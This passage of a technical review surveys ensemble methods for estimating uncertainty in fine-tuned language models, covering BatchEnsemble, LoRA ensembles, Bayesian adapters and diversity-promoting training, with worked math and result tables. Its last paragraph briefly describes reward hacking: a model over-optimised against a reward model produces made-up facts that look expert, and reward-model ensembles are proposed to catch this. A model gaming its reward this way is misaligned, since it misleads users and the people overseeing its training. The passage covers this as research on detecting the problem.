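| One matrix and four pairs of scaling vectors | 16,777,216 + 32,768 | 0.2% |
| One matrix and four rank-8 adapters | 16,777,216 + 262,144 | 1.6% |

For a square weight matrix with $d$ rows, four members increase the parameter count by a fraction $8/d$, so the proportional increase is larger in narrow layers. In the 32-layer image classifier that Wen and colleagues used, four members added 10% to the parameters.

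### Training from random weights

Wen and colleagues split each training batch into $M$ parts, one for each member. Each example therefore updates the shared matrix and only its own member's scaling vectors. With four members and a batch of ordinary size, each member trains on a quarter of the data. To make up for this, they trained for 375 passes over the data instead of 250, and they note that a batch four times as large would have worked as well.

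The members also need different starting points. Wen and colleagues set every entry of the scaling vectors to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, which reverses the sign of about half the entries of $W$ in each member. Because $W$ is itself random at this stage, with entries as likely to be negative as positive, each $W_m$ is as good a random start as $W$. Corresponding entries have the same magnitude in every member, but any two members have opposite signs in about half the positions, so the cosine similarity of their weights is close to zero. One could also add a term to the training loss that pushes the members' predictions apart, but Wen and colleagues report that the random signs gave enough diversity without it.

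### What the 2020 experiments found

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Wen and colleagues compared a four-member BatchEnsemble with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, and a deep ensemble of four separately trained networks.

| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 95.31 | 95.72 | 95.94 | 96.30 |
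| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | 78.32 | 78.89 | 80.32 | 81.02 |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error (%) | 3.27 | 2.89 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) | 9.28 | 8.99 | 8.89 | 6.82 |

BatchEnsemble achieved 64% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. Longer training doesn't seem to explain these gains, because the dropout network also had 375 passes and gained less. In calibration, BatchEnsemble almost matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 but achieved only 16% of the deep ensemble's improvement on CIFAR-100.

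An ensemble of smaller networks can fit in about the same memory as BatchEnsemble. Wen and colleagues trained four 14-layer networks, which together used about 10% more memory than BatchEnsemble. This ensemble reached 95.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.09% on CIFAR-100, better than a single large network but worse than BatchEnsemble.

BatchEnsemble did especially well when data were scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, a single network classified 69.37% of the test images correctly, BatchEnsemble 76.75% and the deep ensemble 76.77%. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on few examples stays close to its initial weights, so members that start out different remain different. With the full training set, BatchEnsemble members disagreed less often than separately trained networks, which they attribute to how little two vectors per matrix can express.

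They also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100 images, which don't fit the CIFAR-10 labels. Both kinds of ensemble made more uncertain predictions than the single network, which tended to be overconfident. Uncertainty was measured by predictive entropy, not by disagreement between members.

The results on language were weaker. Wen and colleagues added BatchEnsemble to the attention layers of a translation model with 213 million parameters and trained it from random weights. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 for English to German and from 2.76 to 2.74 for English to French. On English to German, the model learned about 1.5 times faster, but its final translations scored no better on BLEU, the standard measure of overlap with human translations.

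Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to how people now use pre-trained models. They trained the shared matrices on one image task, froze them, and learned each later task by training only a new pair of scaling vectors per matrix and a new output layer. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, this was about as accurate as a method that adds new units to the network for every task, and it used 50 times less memory. On 100 tasks made from ImageNet, the number of parameters grew only from 25 million to 30 million. Scaling vectors can therefore adapt a frozen matrix to new tasks, at least when the tasks are similar. Wen and colleagues doubted that this would hold for tasks that differ greatly.

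Later work is less favourable to BatchEnsemble as a substitute for a deep ensemble. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) points out that Zamyatin and colleagues' image classification results contradict those from 2020. BatchEnsemble was already behind the deep ensemble in the 2020 tables, so the dispute is about the size of the gap.

### Larger pre-trained models

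*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended BatchEnsemble to large pre-trained models, with up to 325 million parameters for images and about 880 million for text. *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* (Tran and Lakshminarayanan, 2022) describes more efficient ensembling as a key feature of this Google project. To save time, the models by default used scaling vectors only in their last two blocks of layers, and the members shared all earlier layers. Plex also replaced the final layer with one better suited to expressing uncertainty, so results for the complete system don't measure the effect of BatchEnsemble alone.

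Tran and colleagues used BatchEnsemble during pre-training only for the image models. They lacked the computing power to do the same for the text models, so they started from the published weights of T5, a Google language model, and added the scaling vectors during fine-tuning. In a direct comparison on ImageNet, using BatchEnsemble in both stages beat using it only in fine-tuning on all three measures. This matters for ensembles of large language models, which nearly always start from a pre-trained model.

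The text models still benefited. In one test, a model sorted chatbot requests by what the user wanted, and the researchers checked whether its uncertainty could identify requests that fit none of its categories. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the prediction, averaged over the output tokens. On the harder version of the test, where the unsupported requests came from familiar subject areas, AUROC was 0.877 for an ordinary model, 0.884 for a deep ensemble, 0.909 for BatchEnsemble and 0.917 for Monte Carlo dropout. The complete Plex system scored 0.890, lower than BatchEnsemble without the new final layer. BatchEnsemble was also competitive at recognizing whether one sentence follows from another, but dropout was clearly better at detecting toxic comments.

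Tran and colleagues also compared an ordinary ensemble with a larger single model. Moving up one size in their image models took about four times the computation, the same as running four copies. The larger model tended to perform better, and they give this as a reason for using an ensemble that adds little computation to a large model.

### Fitting BatchEnsemble to Mistral-7B

Arteaga and colleagues presented their ensemble at the Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference in January 2025. It uses Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-tuned model with about seven billion parameters. They describe their change to the method as fine-tuning a pre-trained model instead of pre-training an ensemble, but the text models in Plex were already built this way two years earlier. The new parts were the use of LoRA to train the shared weights, how the scaling vectors are initialized, and the application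 to hallucinations.

They build the ensemble as follows:

1. Take each pre-trained matrix as the shared matrix $W$ and freeze it.
2. Give each of the four members its own scaling vectors, with random entries close to 1.
3. Add one LoRA adapter of rank 8 to $W$, which all four members share.
4. Fine-tune on 40,000 examples, training the adapter and the scaling vectors.
5. Add the finished adapter to $W$ and store the sum in its place.

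During fine-tuning, member $m$ therefore uses the matrix

$$W_m = (W + BA) \circ (r_m s_m^\top)$$

Here $BA$ is the adapter, including its constant factor. After the last step, only the sum $W + BA$ remains, which takes as much memory as $W$ did, and each member adds only its scaling vectors.

The merging in step 5 saves memory only because the members share the adapter. If each member had its own, merging would produce four full-sized matrices, so such an ensemble has to keep its adapters separate from the frozen model.

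The adapter can make changes that the scaling vectors can't. Suppose that in the two-by-two example fine-tuning gives

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W + BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1 \\ 0.2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-left entry is no longer zero. With the same input and scaling vectors as before, the first member now gives $(3.89,\ 6.80)$ instead of $(3.8,\ 6.6)$. But the second member uses the same new entry, rescaled by its own vectors. All members therefore share what the model learns through the adapter, including its mistakes.

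For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, fine-tuning trains 65,536 numbers in the shared adapter and 32,768 in the scaling vectors. Each member has only 8,192 trained numbers of its own, compared with 65,536 in an ensemble whose members each have a rank-8 adapter. Arteaga and colleagues put adapters on all the model's modules because they believe this makes the ensemble more diverse. The shared adapters can't make the members differ directly, but they could change how much a given difference in scaling affects the answers.

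To generate text, the ensemble keeps four copies of the input in the batch, one per member. At each step, it averages the members' probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and appends it to all four copies. Each member's prediction is available, so the detector can calculate both the mean of the members' entropies and the entropy of their averaged probabilities.

### Why the scaling vectors start near 1

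Wen and colleagues initialized the scaling vectors with random signs, which would ruin a pre-trained model because much of what it has learned depends on the signs of its weights. Random signs are suitable when training from scratch, since reversing half the signs in a random matrix gives another random matrix. For a pre-trained model, the scaling vectors have to start close to 1 so that each member starts close to the original model.

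To see this in general, suppose the entries of $r_m$ and $s_m$ are independent random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average value of an entry of the member's matrix is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[W_{jl}\, r_{m,j}\, s_{m,l}\bigr] = \mu^2\, W_{jl}$$

The member's matrix is on average equal to the pre-trained one if the mean is 1, and to zero if the mean is 0. With a mean of 0, each entry also has a random sign and a typical size of only $\sigma^2$ times the original.

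For the same two-by-two matrix and input, the unscaled layer gives $(4,\ 6)$. Suppose the random parts of the vectors are $(0.02,\ -0.03)$ for $r$ and $(-0.01,\ 0.02)$ for $s$. Around a mean of 1, the vectors are $(1.02,\ 0.97)$ and $(0.99,\ 1.02)$, and the layer gives $(4.10,\ 5.94)$. Around a mean of 0, it gives $(0.0004,\ -0.0036)$. Almost nothing of the original output remains, and this loss recurs in layer after layer of a language model.

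Arteaga and colleagues saw this effect when they drew the scaling vectors from He initialization and Xavier initialization, two standard methods for setting a network's starting weights, both of which have a mean of 0. The model's answer to a sample question from SQuAD was nonsense. When they kept each method's variance but moved the mean to 1, the answers became coherent.

Scores from before any fine-tuning also suggest that this initialization does no damage. On SQuAD, the original model had an exact-match score of 7.7 and an F1 score of 37.2, compared with 8.1 and 37.9 after the scaling vectors were added. Negative log-likelihood went from 2.78 to 2.77. The exact-match scores are low probably because the untuned model put correct answers inside longer sentences. These scores don't measure disagreement between the members, since four identical copies of the original model would have scored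 about the same.

The two recipes differ in how far the entries scatter around the mean. He initialization sets the variance to $2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Xavier initialization sets it to $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, which also counts the outputs and gives half the variance if the two numbers are equal. How to count inputs for a scaling vector is a matter of convention. With 4096 for both numbers, the standard deviation is 0.022 under He and 0.016 under Xavier. An entry of the member's matrix then typically differs from the pre-trained one by

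$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4}$$

as a proportion of its size, which is about 3.1% for He and 2.2% for Xavier. Even under He, the weights of two members would start with a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

Arteaga and colleagues chose He because its larger variance gave more varied answers that were still coherent, and they argue that more diversity improves uncertainty estimates. Their evidence for this choice is thin, consisting of sample answers to one question. Both recipes were natural candidates because they thought Mistral's developers might have used one of them. But the recipes are meant to keep signals at a stable size as they pass through a network of random weights, which is no particular reason to use either variance for multipliers that start near 1. A larger variance might have made the members differ more without making the answers incoherent.

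## Ensembles of low-rank adapters

In the Mistral-7B ensemble that Arteaga and colleagues built, all four members shared one LoRA adapter and differed only in their scaling vectors. A LoRA ensemble has no scaling vectors and gives each member adapters of its own. Every member uses the same frozen pre-trained matrix $W$, and member $m$ adds its own correction:

$$W_m = W + B_m A_m$$

Wang and colleagues introduced ensembles of low-rank adapters in 2023. Earlier ensembles of fine-tuned language models stored a full copy of the model for each member, which limited them to models such as GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

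Take the same small matrix and input as before, and give two members different corrections:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},\quad x = (1,\ 2),\quad B_1A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The frozen layer gives $(4,\ 6)$, the first member $(4.1,\ 6.2)$ and the second member $(4.2,\ 5.8)$. The lower-left entry is now 0.2 in the first member and still zero in the second, a difference that scaling vectors can't produce.

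A rank-8 adapter adds 65,536 numbers per member to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, but most ensembles adapt only some of the model's matrices. Wang and colleagues adapted two in each attention layer (the part of the model that combines information from different positions in the text), known as the query and value matrices. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, did the same with Mistral-7b. Each of its 32 layers has a 4096 by 4096 query matrix and a value matrix with only 1024 rows, so a member needs

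$$32 \times (65{,}536 + 40{,}960) = 3{,}407{,}872$$

numbers. Five members need about 17 million, or 0.2% of the model's seven billion.

### Where the differences come from

Because every adapter starts with $B$ at zero, all members make identical predictions at first, and any disagreement has to develop during fine-tuning.

The random $A$ matters from the first training step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix $W_m$. By the chain rule, the gradient is $G A_m^\top$ for $B_m$ and $B_m^\top G$ for $A_m$. Since $B_m$ is zero, the gradient for $A_m$ is zero too, and only $B_m$ moves. After one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the correction is

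$$B_m A_m = -\eta\, G A_m^\top A_m$$

If two members see the same examples, they have the same $G$ but follow different parts of it, which $A_m^\top A_m$ picks out. With 8 rows of 4096 random numbers each, two such matrices pick out almost unrelated parts. The members' weights therefore move in nearly unrelated directions. However, both moves reduce the same loss on the same examples, so the predictions may still change in similar ways. (Most experiments use an optimizer called AdamW, which rescales the gradient entry by entry. This changes the formula but not the reason the members separate.)

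The members also differ because each one trains on the questions in its own random order, which gives it different batches and gradients.

Wang and colleagues tested the two sources separately on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. They trained five adapters with different data orders but the same starting weights, then five with different starting weights but the same data order. The ensemble beat its members with either source alone, but data order contributed more. In deep ensembles, the starting weights usually matter most. A plausible reason for the difference is that networks with different random weights make different predictions from the beginning, while adapters with different $A$ matrices start with the same predictions. The result comes from one dataset and one model, and they caution that the two contributions are hard to separate exactly. They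 recommend using both. Neither source was designed to create disagreement, and later methods deliberately make the adapters differ.

### The first tests, on LLaMA-13b

The main 2023 experiments used LLaMA-13b, now an old model, with five adapters and six multiple-choice tests: CommonsenseQA, the school science questions in OpenBookQA and in the easy and challenge parts of ARC, and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU. Each adapter went through the training questions 20 times.

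Ensembles of five adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than their individual members were on average. To measure the effect of ensemble size, Wang and colleagues trained 20 adapters and tested randomly selected subsets of different sizes. Accuracy, calibration and negative log-likelihood kept improving as the ensemble grew, but each additional member helped less.

They also tried two kinds of ensemble that need fewer computing resources. One of them, the last-layer ensemble, freezes every layer except the last and trains several versions of that layer. The table compares it with the LoRA ensemble.

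| Test | Training questions | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, last layer | Neg. log-likelihood, LoRA | Neg. log-likelihood, last layer | Calibration error, LoRA | Calibration error, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
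| ARC challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 2.72 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 4.04 | 1.72 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The LoRA ensemble was more accurate on every test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the final layer alone can't change the model enough to learn these tasks.

The LoRA ensemble did less well in the other columns. Giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 yields a negative log-likelihood of 1.39. The ensemble scored worse than that on ARC challenge and both parts of MMLU, although it answered many more questions correctly than chance. On MMLU STEM it was right 41% of the time, with a calibration error of 40 percentage points. If this error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%. The ensemble performed worst on the dataset with the fewest training questions.

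The other low-compute ensemble needs only one trained adapter and uses dropout, which sets a random part of the adapter's input to zero at each training step. Dropout is normally switched off after training, but leaving it on makes the model's answer vary from run to run, and several runs can be averaged as if they came from different members. With five runs, Wang and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over a single model, much smaller than the gain from five separately trained adapters. Since the dropout acted only on the adapter's input, each run still used the same frozen model and the same learned correction with parts missing.

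### Reducing overconfidence without losing the ensemble's gain

Averaging reduces overconfidence only if the members assign high probability to different answers. If all five assign nearly all their probability to the same wrong answer, so does their average. Wang and colleagues found that with ensembling alone, negative log-likelihood still rose sharply on several of the tests as training went on, so they combined ensembling with regularization, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the model.

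Their most effective method was a very strong weight decay on $B$. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With step size $\gamma$, decay strength $\lambda$ and the optimizer's normalized gradient $g$, the update is

$$B_t = (1 - \gamma\lambda)\,B_{t-1} - \gamma\, g_{t-1}$$

(The paper prints the decay term with the opposite sign, which would make $B$ grow.) The step size was 0.00005. At the usual decay strength of 0.01, each step shrinks $B$ by one part in two million, which has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues used strengths $\lambda$ from 100 to 1,000, which removed between 0.5% and 5% of $B$ per step. Entries of the normalized gradient are rarely much larger than 1, so the shrinkage cancels the update once an entry of $B$ reaches about $1/\lambda$, which is between 0.01 and 0.001. This keeps $B$ small while still letting the adapter change.

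Strong decay improved calibration and prevented the sharp rise in negative log-likelihood, but it usually lowered accuracy. Combining it with ensembling consistently gave the best negative log-likelihood. Applying decay to $A$ alone left the model overconfident, and applying it to both matrices greatly reduced accuracy.

They also tried KL regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss for predictions that differ from the pre-trained model's, and early stopping, which ends training after one to three passes instead of 20. When either was strong, the gain from ensembling could disappear, because pooling doesn't help when all members predict the same thing. A strong KL penalty pulls every member toward the pre-trained model's predictions, and early stopping gives members that started out identical little time to diverge.

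This problem was smallest with weight decay, which limits the size of the weights but doesn't directly restrict the predictions. The members also still had 20 passes to move apart. Anyone using disagreement as a warning sign should therefore calibrate the members carefully, because some methods make their confidence more realistic by making the members more alike.

### How uncertainty changes during fine-tuning

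Balabanov and Linander tracked predictive entropy and mutual information over ten passes through the training data. They trained separate ensembles of five Mistral-7b adapters on CommonsenseQA and the same two parts of MMLU. They took much smaller training steps than Wang and colleagues to see when the members began to overfit, fitting the training questions at the expense of new ones.

On CommonsenseQA, the loss on held-out questions was lowest after the third pass. It then rose, although accuracy hardly changed, because the members became more confident in their wrong answers. The ensemble's loss rose much less than a single member's because the members were confident in different answers, which kept their average more cautious and mutual information high.

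Some of the disagreement in a LoRA ensemble therefore comes from overfitting. After the third pass, when the members predicted best, the ensemble's predictions were uncertain on many questions where its members hardly disagreed. Training for longer increases disagreement but makes the members' predictions worse, so anyone building a detector has to trade one against the other.

On the two parts of MMLU, five members did no better than one. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, of about 400 questions each, which the members overfitted before learning anything general. That can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues reported gains with nearly identical training sets. Wang's group used a different model, steps 40 times larger and twice as many passes. Balabanov and Linander also penalized the size of $BA$ heavily on these tests, which, combined with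 the smaller steps and fewer passes, may have kept their members too close together.

The ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA also answered MMLU questions, which it had not seen in training. After the third pass, many of its wrong answers on STEM questions had high predictive entropy but low mutual information. The members' predictions were uncertain but similar, so a detector based on disagreement alone would miss these errors, but one based on total uncertainty could catch them. With further training, mutual information increased more for wrong STEM answers than for right ones. On social science questions, predictive entropy fell instead, and the ensemble gave more answers that were confident and wrong.

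Balabanov and Linander interpret the STEM result as a limit of the model's design and classify such limits as aleatoric uncertainty. One of their examples is the square root of 123456789, which a model of that time might be unable to compute however much it was trained. But a square root has only one correct value, so this is better described as an inability that every ensemble member shares.

The same study tested whether uncertainty could distinguish the subject an ensemble was trained on from other subjects. For the ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA, AUROC was above 0.5 but not close to 1. For the one trained on STEM questions, it was below 0.5 because the ensemble was more uncertain about new STEM questions than about subjects it had not trained on. Wang and colleagues used the probability of the top answer as their score and also found AUROC values around or below 0.5 in some tests.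 They suspect that a model can't recognize questions as unfamiliar if it has learned to answer them. In these cases, uncertainty seems to depend more on how hard a question is than on how familiar it is, which makes it less useful for recognizing new subjects but not necessarily for finding wrong answers.

### Bayesian adapters and the 2026 comparisons

A Bayesian adapter replaces some of the adapter's fixed weights with probability distributions, each described by, for example, a mean and a variance. The system answers a question by drawing several sets of weights from these distributions, running the model with each set and averaging the predictions.

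Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, compared an ensemble of independently trained adapters with dropout and five Bayesian methods. Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter and estimates the distribution afterwards. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each entry of $A$ during training and keeps $B$ fixed at test time. TFB searches for a suitable amount of random variation to add to an adapter that has already been trained. C-LoRA makes the variation depend on the question. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DALorRA, leaves $A$ and $B$ alone and places random switches between them:

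$$W' = W + B D A$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight outer products, each of a column of $B$ and a row of $A$, and each diagonal entry of $D$ turns one of them on or off. Training fits the probability that each entry is one, which adds only 520 parameters to the adapters' almost 4.5 million.

The table gives averages over six question-answering tests with Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from the results that Zhang and colleagues report for each test.

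| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 85.1 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| Dropout | 85.2 | 11.2 | 0.67 |
| LoRA ensemble | 85.8 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 84.5 | 5.5 | 0.78 |
| BLoB | 84.5 | 4.7 | 0.43 |
| TFB | 84.3 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| C-LoRA | 84.3 | 8.9 | 0.55 |
| DALorRA | 85.1 | 4.1 | 0.43 |

The LoRA ensemble had the highest accuracy on four of the six tests and on average. It beat dropout on all three measures, as it had in 2023. But its calibration error was only slightly lower than a single adapter's, while four of the five Bayesian methods cut that error by more than half.

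Overfitting is probably part of the explanation. Training ran for 5,000 steps of four questions each, or about 31 passes over the smallest training set (640 questions) and about two over the largest (9,427). The ensemble's calibration error was 14.7% with the smallest set and 7.4% with the largest, though the tasks also differed. The ensemble averaged ordinary fine-tuned adapters, and the strong weight decay that Wang and colleagues used might have narrowed its gap to the Bayesian methods.

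The ensemble's calibration also depended on the base model. On the test with 640 training questions, its calibration error was 28.7% with the older Llama-2-7B, almost twice as high as with Llama-3.1-8B. DALorRA's error was 7.8% with both models.

Ensembling helped much more when the questions were unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on college chemistry and physics:

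| Calibration error (%) | OpenBookQA | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 9.8 | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| Dropout | 9.8 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| LoRA ensemble | 8.2 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| BLoB | 3.4 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| DALorRA | 3.1 | 14.6 | 15.5 |

One would expect this if separately trained adapters agree on questions like those in their training data and disagree on others. However, the chemistry and physics sets have only about 100 questions each, and the ensemble's error on chemistry varied by about six percentage points between repeated runs. Four of the five Bayesian methods were still better calibrated than the ensemble on both subjects, but the fifth, C-LoRA, was worse on both.

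A Bayesian adapter takes less training time and storage than an ensemble, but it still requires running the model several times. With ten draws per question, BLoB took about ten times as long to evaluate as a single adapter.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) also try to obtain many members from one training run. They make both $A$ and $B$ random and generate each from a smaller random matrix. An ordinary adapter is the special case with no randomness. Training took about 1.2 times as long as for an ordinary adapter. In the best case, they report an 84% reduction in calibration error on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

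In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) sample ensemble members during training instead of fitting a distribution. Their sampler adds random noise to each training step and uses several of the weight settings it passes through as members. They report that the method matched or beat leading alternatives in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Their proof that the sampler converges doesn't guarantee that the members represent widely separated solutions in the right proportions, because the measure of convergence it uses can look good even when those proportions are wrong.

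Results from reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them, suggest that the best method depends on the starting model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared LoRA ensembles with dropout and with two methods that keep the language model frozen: an ensemble of small networks on top of it, and a single Bayesian final layer. When the starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 models, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better than the two methods that kept the model frozen. When the starting model had already been trained to score answers, those two methods improved considerably, and the Bayesian final layer performed best in most settings. Last-layer ensembles may therefore have done poorly on LLaMA-13b partly because the starting model had not been prepared for the task.

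Most of these comparisons score the averaged prediction, which can be well calibrated even if the individual runs barely disagree. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that used disagreement directly. Their models wrote free-form answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and the confidence score was the share of answers from different draws that matched exactly. The score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.82 for both DALorRA and BLoB, 0.81 for TFB and 0.78 for C-LoRA. The test did not include an ensemble of separately trained adapters.

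## Training methods that make members differ

LoRA adapters trained on the same questions from different random starts usually disagree to some extent, but the random starts give no control over how much or about what. Several methods deliberately increase disagreement by changing each member's training data, its adapter size, the point its weights are pulled towards, or its loss.

### Different data for each member

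*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) trains ensembles of language models to search for high-scoring proteins, molecules and quantum circuits. The models generate candidates, receive a score for each and learn from the scores. The default ensemble has 16 members, which share one model and differ only in a LoRA adapter on the final layer. The shared model is trained along with the adapters, whereas an ordinary LoRA ensemble keeps it frozen.

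Menet and colleagues separate the members by resampling the data. An ordinary resample draws $N$ times with replacement from $N$ examples, which requires having all the examples in advance. In POETS, new ones keep arriving. But when $N$ is large, the number of times an example appears in a resample follows almost exactly a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each member can therefore draw a random weight for every new response:

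$$w \sim \text{Poisson}(1),\qquad P(w = k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

Each member's training leaves out about 37% of the responses, counts another 37% once, and counts the rest two or more times. Members should then agree on conclusions that many responses support and differ on those that depend on a few.

Resampling made the original deep ensembles worse, but it should do less harm in POETS because the shared model learns from all members' weighted data. The probability that a response is left out of all 16 members' data is $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million, so only the adapters lose a noticeable amount of data.

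To test whether resampling mattered, Menet and colleagues blended the random weights with equal ones:

$$w' = \lambda w + (1 - \lambda)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives full resampling. At $\lambda = 0$, every member trains on the same data, and only the random starting values of the adapters' $A$ matrices can make the members differ. The paper concluded that resampling was a key source of disagreement.

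The adapters also needed a learning rate 10 to 100 times that of the shared model. In the best runs, disagreement came close to its maximum within the first 5% of training, then slowly declined as the members converged on the same solution. That suits a search, which should explore first and converge later, but a hallucination detector needs members that, after training, still disagree about whatever they haven't learned.

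Menet and colleagues also tested whether the members disagreed more where they were wrong. Each member's probabilities imply a predicted score for a molecule, so they compared the variance of these predictions with the squared error of their average. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.50 on three drug-design tasks. Under their assumptions, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble could reach only about 0.58, because a prediction with high variance can still be right by luck. This is good evidence that disagreement increased with error, although the test used molecules and a model with only 47 million parameters.

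### Higher adapter rank

A higher rank lets an adapter make more complicated changes to the model, which gives members more ways to differ. When Menet and colleagues raised the rank from 16 to 256, disagreement increased consistently, and ranks 128 and 256 gave the best searches. They measured disagreement by mutual information (which they call Jensen-Shannon divergence), divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. They define this measure over whole responses, so differences in wording can produce a high value. Suppose a response has 200 positions where either of two interchangeable words would do. At each position, independently, one member picks the first word with probability 0.6 and the other member picks it with probability 0.4. The mutual information at one position is only 0.029 bits, but over the whole response the measure exceeds 0.98, even though the two members' responses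 always mean the same thing.

A higher rank can also make members more alike. The first step of plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to $G A_m^\top A_m$, where $G$ is the gradient that both members share. If each $A_m$ has $r$ random rows of length $k$, the cosine similarity between two members' first steps is about

$$\frac{r}{r + k + 1}$$

With $k = 768$, this value is 0.01 at rank 8 but 0.33 at rank 384. At high rank, both adapters can follow most of the same gradient.

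Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added pairs of adapters to small language models and raised the adapters' rank from 8 to half the model's width. The spread between members fell by 17% in the narrowest model (width 192) but rose by about 75% in the widest (width 768). They trained only one pair per setting, so some of this may be chance. The members' individual predictions improved with rank at every width, so a higher rank may be useful even where it doesn't increase disagreement.

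### Pulling each member towards its own random point

Ordinary weight decay pulls every member's weights towards zero. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed pulling each member towards its own starting values instead. In the version described in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), these target points, or anchors, come from a chosen random distribution. Each member keeps its anchor $\theta_m^{\text{anc}}$ throughout training and minimizes a loss that *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification* (2022) writes as

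$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta_m) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta_m - \theta_m^{\text{anc}}\rVert^2$$

A model with a single weight shows how this should separate members. Let the data favour the value $\hat\theta$ with strength $a$, so that the loss is $a(\theta_m - \hat\theta)^2 + \lambda(\theta_m - \theta_m^{\text{anc}})^2$. Its minimum is at

$$\theta_m = \frac{a\,\hat\theta + \lambda\,\theta_m^{\text{anc}}}{a + \lambda}$$

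The distance between two members is therefore $\lambda/(a+\lambda)$ times the distance between their anchors. With $\lambda = 1$, members are 1% as far apart as their anchors if $a = 99$ and just as far apart if $a = 0$. Members end up close together where data are plentiful and keep their random differences where the data carry no information. Ordinary weight decay would give both members the same value in either case.

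The same example shows that anchored members can vary too little. If the anchor distribution is also the Bayesian prior, the weight's standard deviation across anchored members is one tenth of that under the exact Bayesian posterior when $a = 99$. The two are equal when $a = 0$, where the data leave the weight undetermined. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* lists such weights as one of two cases in which anchoring gives the exact Bayesian answer.

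Arteaga and colleagues tried anchoring in their Mistral-7B BatchEnsemble and called it noise injection. Anchoring can be unstable in larger models, so they added a normalization term. The noise lowered hallucination detection accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points on all three of their tests and also made the model's answers less accurate, although they had hypothesized that it would make members more diverse and improve the uncertainty estimates. One possible reason is that anchors can make these members differ only through their scaling vectors, which hold few weights and already start from different random values.

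### Penalizing similar adapters

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a diversity term to the loss when training reward models. A language model trained too long against a reward model learns to produce text that the reward model scores too highly, such as made-up facts that suggest expertise. An ensemble of reward models could flag such text if its members scored it differently, but Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates and suspected that the members were too similar.

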